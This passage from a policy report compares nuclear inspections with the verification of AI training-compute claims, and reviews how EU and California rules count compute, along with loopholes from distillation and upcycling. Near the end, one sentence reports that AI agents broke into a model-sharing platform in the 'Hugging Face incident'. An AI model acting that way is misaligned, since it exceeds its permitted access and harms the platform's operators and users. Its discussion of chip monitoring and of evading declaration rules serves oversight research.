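Here Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and σ is a known constant, 4.1 × 10⁻²⁵ square centimetres, that measures how readily calcium-40 absorbs them. For Φ = 10²², roughly what such a reactor accumulates in forty years at half its capacity, the ratio is 0.0041. If a state claimed to have run the reactor half as much, inspectors would expect a ratio of about 0.002. They repeat the measurement at many points and use a computer model of the reactor to convert the results into the total amount of plutonium produced.

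Laboratories can measure the atoms to within a few percent, but Fetter puts the accuracy of the final estimate at about 10% because the model and the operating history are uncertain. That figure assumes that the state provides details of the reactor's design and genuine operating records. Fetter expected to need several dozen measurement points, while *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) describes several hundred samples. The method also can't distinguish plutonium production from tritium production. Tritium is another weapons material, and some reactors make it with the same neutrons.

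Albright estimates that the fuel North Korea unloaded in 1994 contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium. The graphite should have indicated a lifetime total of about 25 kilograms if this was the reactor's original fuel, and about 39 if North Korea had replaced all the fuel in 1989. With a graphite estimate accurate to 10% and good measurements of the unloaded fuel, inspectors could probably have told these two histories apart, but they could not have found a missing 100 grams. In a programme that had made 1,000 kilograms, a 10% error would be 100 kilograms, enough for about twenty bombs.

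Fetter wanted physical evidence because people who know a plant well can invent a consistent false history for it. One of his examples is a reactor whose operators hide that they once replaced the fuel, as many suspected North Korea of doing. Forgers of old paper records have to match the paper and ink, but Fetter warned that a state could alter computer files "easily and without detection".

### South Africa's uranium

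South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that its declaration was complete. The main question was how much highly enriched uranium a pilot plant had made between 1977 and 1990. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and leftovers, called tails, with less. The plant doesn't create or destroy any uranium-235, so

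uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + in the tails + losses

If South Africa had kept some of the product secret, the amounts on the right would have added up to less than the feed. The tails alone are poor evidence of what a plant made. Fetter calculates that 1,000 kilograms of tails could be left over from making 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel. Another rare form, uranium-234, can help distinguish the two, because its concentration in the tails differs by 10% to 12% between the two cases. But its concentration in natural uranium can also vary by more than 10%, so inspectors need to know which ore the plant used.

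The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes an apparent discrepancy in the balance that inspectors calculated for the pilot plant. A likely cause was poor measurement of the tails, which had little financial value. According to Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons, the tails were held in more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product did. If the tails contained 600 kilograms of uranium-235 and the product 300, a 5% error in measuring the tails would be 30 kilograms, or a tenth of the uranium-235 in the product.

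The inspectors reduced the uncertainty by checking the plant's operating history. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s. The team compared thousands of these records, which covered electricity use, transfers of material, how each stage ran, and the amounts going in and out. It also worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, allowing for breakdowns and chemical losses. A forger would have had to make all these records agree with one another and with the uranium in storage.

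By September 1993, after 22 inspection missions, the discrepancy was much smaller. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) calls it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium balance was consistent and that the plant could have made the declared amount of highly enriched uranium. Neither report gives the size of the discrepancy, so outsiders can't tell how much material might fit within the remaining uncertainty. A similar discrepancy at a larger plant, designed to make only reactor fuel, was still unresolved.

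In March 1993, between the two reports, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it signed the safeguards agreement. The inspectors had already visited Vastrap, a desert site, where they saw a corrugated metal building and found no evidence of nuclear testing. No test had taken place, but Stumpf says South Africa had prepared two test shafts there and put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987.

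Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to reveal the weapons, because the declaration covered only existing material and facilities. An audit found that all the highly enriched uranium from the weapons had gone back into the declared stock. The declaration could therefore be complete under the rules without mentioning the weapons. AI rules that required disclosure only of training runs would similarly let developers leave out teacher models.

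### How far the comparison with AI goes

North Korea's declaration implied specific results that the samples contradicted, which showed it was wrong even though nobody could work out what had really happened. An inspector can test claims about an AI model in the same way, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did when they found the apparent mistake in Pythia's documentation without reconstructing the training. Agreement proves less than a mismatch, since South Africa's records fitted its uranium but a slightly different history could have fitted it too.

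Several authors use nuclear inspections as a model for AI agreements. Shavit notes that the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, much as the same chips can train harmless or dangerous models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also requires declarations to be "correct and complete", and defines a complete declaration as one that omits no large group of AI chips and no large-scale use of them.

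The comparison is weakest on physical evidence. Plutonium-241 decays at the same rate whatever a government does, so inspectors could use the swabs to date the separation. Weights can't be dated this way, because the same update produces the same numbers in any year. A model that knows about a recent event must have had some training after it, but that doesn't show when the rest of the training took place or how much there was. A developer can also delete an embarrassing checkpoint in seconds, and has nothing like 200 cubic metres of waste to hide. Shavit adds that people can copy a model's weights undetectably, whereas a state that wants more plutonium has to make it.

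Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for stray particles from nuclear work. Nuclear inspections also offer no model for checking how people use software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, while AI experts have no equally accepted way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This is less of a problem for questions about a model's ancestry, because some lineage tests have a known rate of false alarms. Baker is fairly optimistic about agreements based on chips, partly because far fewer places make advanced chips than produce uranium, which should make chip accounting easier.

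The IAEA's record also suggests that completeness is much harder to verify than correctness. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant amount of material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But those safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. In three of the four states where the agency investigated undeclared facilities, including North Korea, it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In 2021, even with the wider powers it gained in the 1990s, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of 132 states. AI inspectors would probably need similar tips to find a secret data centre.

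*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites North Korea as evidence that inspections can detect violations. The first mismatches appeared within about two months, but the inspectors lost access before they could measure how much plutonium was missing. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* uses the case to argue for monitoring a reactor while it runs, because inspectors would then keep everything they learned before a state expelled them. AI inspectors could likewise keep the hashes that a developer published during training, but they could not check anything until the developer handed over the matching data.

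## Who must prove what: AI laws and draft AI agreements

As with South Africa's dismantled weapons, what an AI developer can leave out of a declaration depends on what the rules cover, above all what they count as training compute. The European Union, California and New York all use compute thresholds, but they don't all count the same things toward them.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission enforces these rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission presumes that the model poses a "systemic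 risk". Its provider, the company that puts it on the European market, then has to test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10²³ as the lower threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

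| Compute used for | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer reused | Counts | Counts as the original training run |
| Generating training text that stays private | Counts, including discarded text | Not mentioned |
| Generating training text that is public | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
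| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

The EU total is therefore more than run compute and less than lineage compute. Anthropic's disclosure left open whether later training by the same company belongs to the same model. Under the EU guidelines it does, so the hypothetical continuation of Claude Opus 4 would count as 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its last stage.

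The Commission leaves out public AI-generated text because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. It doesn't say why it leaves out the teacher model's training, but one reason may be to avoid counting that training again for every student model.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning took little compute, many companies did it, and the known relationships between compute and performance covered only pretraining. They acknowledged that improvements after pretraining can be equivalent to increasing training compute by as much as 5 to 20 times. Their case has weakened since, because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the difference between models such as GPT-4o and o3.

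Providers may estimate their compute from chip hours or from the 6ND rule, as long as they believe the result is within 30% of the actual amount. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

### An upcycled model and a distilled model

Jiang and colleagues built Marco-Mini, a model with 17.3 billion parameters, from Qwen3-0.6B. Marco-Mini's last training run took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, and training Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3 × 10²³. (The guidelines list an unnamed model with the same parameter count and compute as Qwen3-0.6B, and 36 trillion training tokens.) If one company trained both models, the EU total is 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP plus whatever compute it used to rewrite training text in private. That would make Marco-Mini a general-purpose model, far below the threshold for systemic risk.

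The answer changes if a different company did the upcycling. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Marco-Mini's last run used a fifth, so the company would probably have no duties under this rule, even though it had made the model almost thirty times larger. The rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

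The one-third rule can also leave nobody responsible for a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second added only 31% of the original compute.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute has to use a fixed limit, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP, this limit is a tenth of what it would have been if the first developer had published the figure.

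The hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and its teacher used 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write the student's training text. If the text stays private, the student's EU total is 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. That total excludes the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher. The student is also far below California's threshold.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's. Even the June version would probably not have covered this student model, whose compute cost about $1.4 million at the prices used earlier.

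Under the EU rules, the same weights can be presumed dangerous or not depending on whether the training text was publicly accessible. Suppose a larger student has 60 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens from the same teacher. Training takes 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the total of 1.7 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold. If the text was publicly accessible, only the training compute would count, which is below the threshold.

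### Who declares, and what follows from silence

Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes, until someone shows otherwise, that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their compute in advance, this can mean notifying before training starts. In the notification, the provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it.

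The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It has to supply evidence, such as test results, the model's size and a description of its data, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safety measures don't count, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it agrees, but the provider has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

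This procedure spares a provider from having to prove how it trained its model, which is hard. Once compute has triggered the presumption, the provider can contest it by showing what the model can do. Below 10²⁵ FLOP, the burden of proof is on the Commission. It can classify a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, only if it concludes that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to what the law presumes above that threshold. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

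Failing to notify the Commission is itself a breach. The Commission can still classify the model, and the provider's duties start when the model met the legal condition, not when the Commission found out. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November open letter in which three organisations and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. Few staff are available for this, as the evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports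 that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office can ask for the technical documentation that providers have to keep, which covers the training process. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

A secret teacher model might fall under the Act even if its developer never sells it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are out of scope. Under the guidelines, a model also counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. Writing the training text for a commercial chatbot arguably fits that description, though no court has ruled on the question.

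California requires less disclosure. A developer has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer also has to publish its safety framework, but neither document has to state the training compute. A developer that wrongly believes, or pretends to believe, that its training compute is below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold publishes nothing, so the state has no declaration to check.

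### Draft international agreements

Draft agreements between states usually put more of the burden on developers. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published one that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before it started, with the training code and an estimate of the compute. The agency's staff could ask to see the data under supervision, and could refuse a run if they didn't get enough access. The draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

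Under these limits, Marco-Mini's last run and the small student's training would each need a report, although neither comes close to the American thresholds. Training a new teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP would be illegal, but the draft can't undo the training of existing teachers.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A (2026) relies more on monitoring what chips do. Data centres that only run finished models would use approved software and a list of approved weights. As in Cankaya's design, inspectors would check randomly chosen outputs by recomputing them from recorded network traffic. If an input is missing, inspectors can't reproduce the output, so a gap in the records looks the same as a violation. Shavit's scheme treats gaps similarly. Inspectors who control the computers used for the check might also see trade secrets and users' private messages.

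Plan A would let developers publish better training methods, on the assumption that only monitored data centres would have enough chips to use them dangerously. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this part of the plan. Plan A estimates that monitoring could, at best, leave about 0.1% of the world's compute uncovered. For every ten million H100-equivalent chips in the world, that is 10,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months. If that is enough compute for a frontier model, the objection is serious, although someone would have to gather the chips unnoticed.

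### False alarms and the burden of proof

Suppose an inspector tests 202 models, of which 200 comply with a compute limit and 2 violate it. The test catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant models. It should flag

0.95 × 2 = 1.9 violators and 0.05 × 200 = 10 compliant models

Only 1.9 of the 11.9 flagged models, or 16%, are real violations. Although the test is right 95% of the time, a flagged model is probably compliant, because compliant models far outnumber violators. If the inspector ran a second, equally accurate test on the flagged models, about 0.5 compliant models and 1.8 violators would remain flagged, so 78% of the flags would be correct. This improvement requires the two tests to make unrelated errors. If both tests depended on a developer's badly kept logs, they would tend to be wrong about the same developer.

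Someone has to decide what happens to the twelve flagged developers when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose 30% of honest developers have records too poor to clear themselves, violators never clear themselves, and an inspector who has to prove a violation succeeds half the time.

| Who has to prove what | Honest developers penalised | Violators penalised |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector has to prove a violation by a flagged developer | 0 | About 1 |
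| Each flagged developer has to prove that it complied | 3 | 1.9 |
| Every developer has to prove that it complied | 60 | 2 |

Shifting the burden of proof to flagged developers catches about one more violator and penalises three honest developers. This is worth doing if letting a violator go is more than about three times as bad as penalising an innocent company. Many people would accept that trade-off for an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe. Demanding proof from every developer is much harder to defend, since it penalises another 57 honest developers and catches only 0.1 more violators on average.

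These results depend mostly on the quality of the records. If only 1% of honest developers couldn't clear themselves, the second rule would penalise 0.1 of them on average and the third would penalise 2. Requiring developers to commit to records during training therefore makes it much fairer to put the burden of proof on them later. Without that requirement, a university group that lost its logs would fail, while a violator that had planned ahead might pass with convincing false logs, contrary to the assumption in the table.

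The size of the penalty matters too. A provider that fails to rebut the EU presumption has to test its model and report incidents, which is expensive but doesn't imply that it cheated. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute alone if regulators can remove them later. The same rule would be much harsher if the penalty were a fine, the withdrawal of the model or, between states, the end of the agreement. A sensible compromise is to let a flag trigger further inspection, and to put the burden of proof on the developer only for records it was already required to keep.

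### Models older than the rules

Developers of older models had no such instruction. The EU gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain a model or remove data from it if that is impossible, or if information about the training data is missing or disproportionately hard to recover. But they must say what is missing and justify it.

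Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) finds only partial answers to whether an old model could lose its grace period if it is changed after the cutoff. The Commission treats a provider's further training as part of the same model, so a company might keep updating an old model and claim the later deadline for all of it. That advantage will be gone by August 2027, but an international agreement that permanently exempted old models would always have this problem.

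Such an agreement would also tempt developers to pass off new models as old ones. States could prevent this by having every developer submit a hash of each existing model's weights on the day the rules take effect. A model without a matching hash would count as new. The hash wouldn't reveal how the developer trained the old model, but honest developers could comply without reconstructing training records they never kept.

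### A lower threshold and capability tests

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. According to IT之家, McCandlish says that the company called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that relying on this figure alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he considers its training more efficient.

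Better training methods would cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months, at the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated. Heim and Koessler point out that better methods also bring smaller companies above any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it if those companies' models turn out to be harmless. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of its compute threshold a priority for 2026 but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. That order seems wrong, since the Commission needs those criteria for capable models that stay below the threshold.

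McCandlish also wants rules to take into account what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, then use capability tests to decide which safety measures a developer needs. Compute is easy to calculate and available before training, while tests need a finished or nearly finished model and are harder to carry out well. Combining the two would help with distillation, because a test of the small student's hacking skills gives the same result whether or not anyone knows about its teacher. But a capability test can't replace a compute count in an agreement to limit training, because a state could break its promise, end up with a mediocre model and still pass every test.
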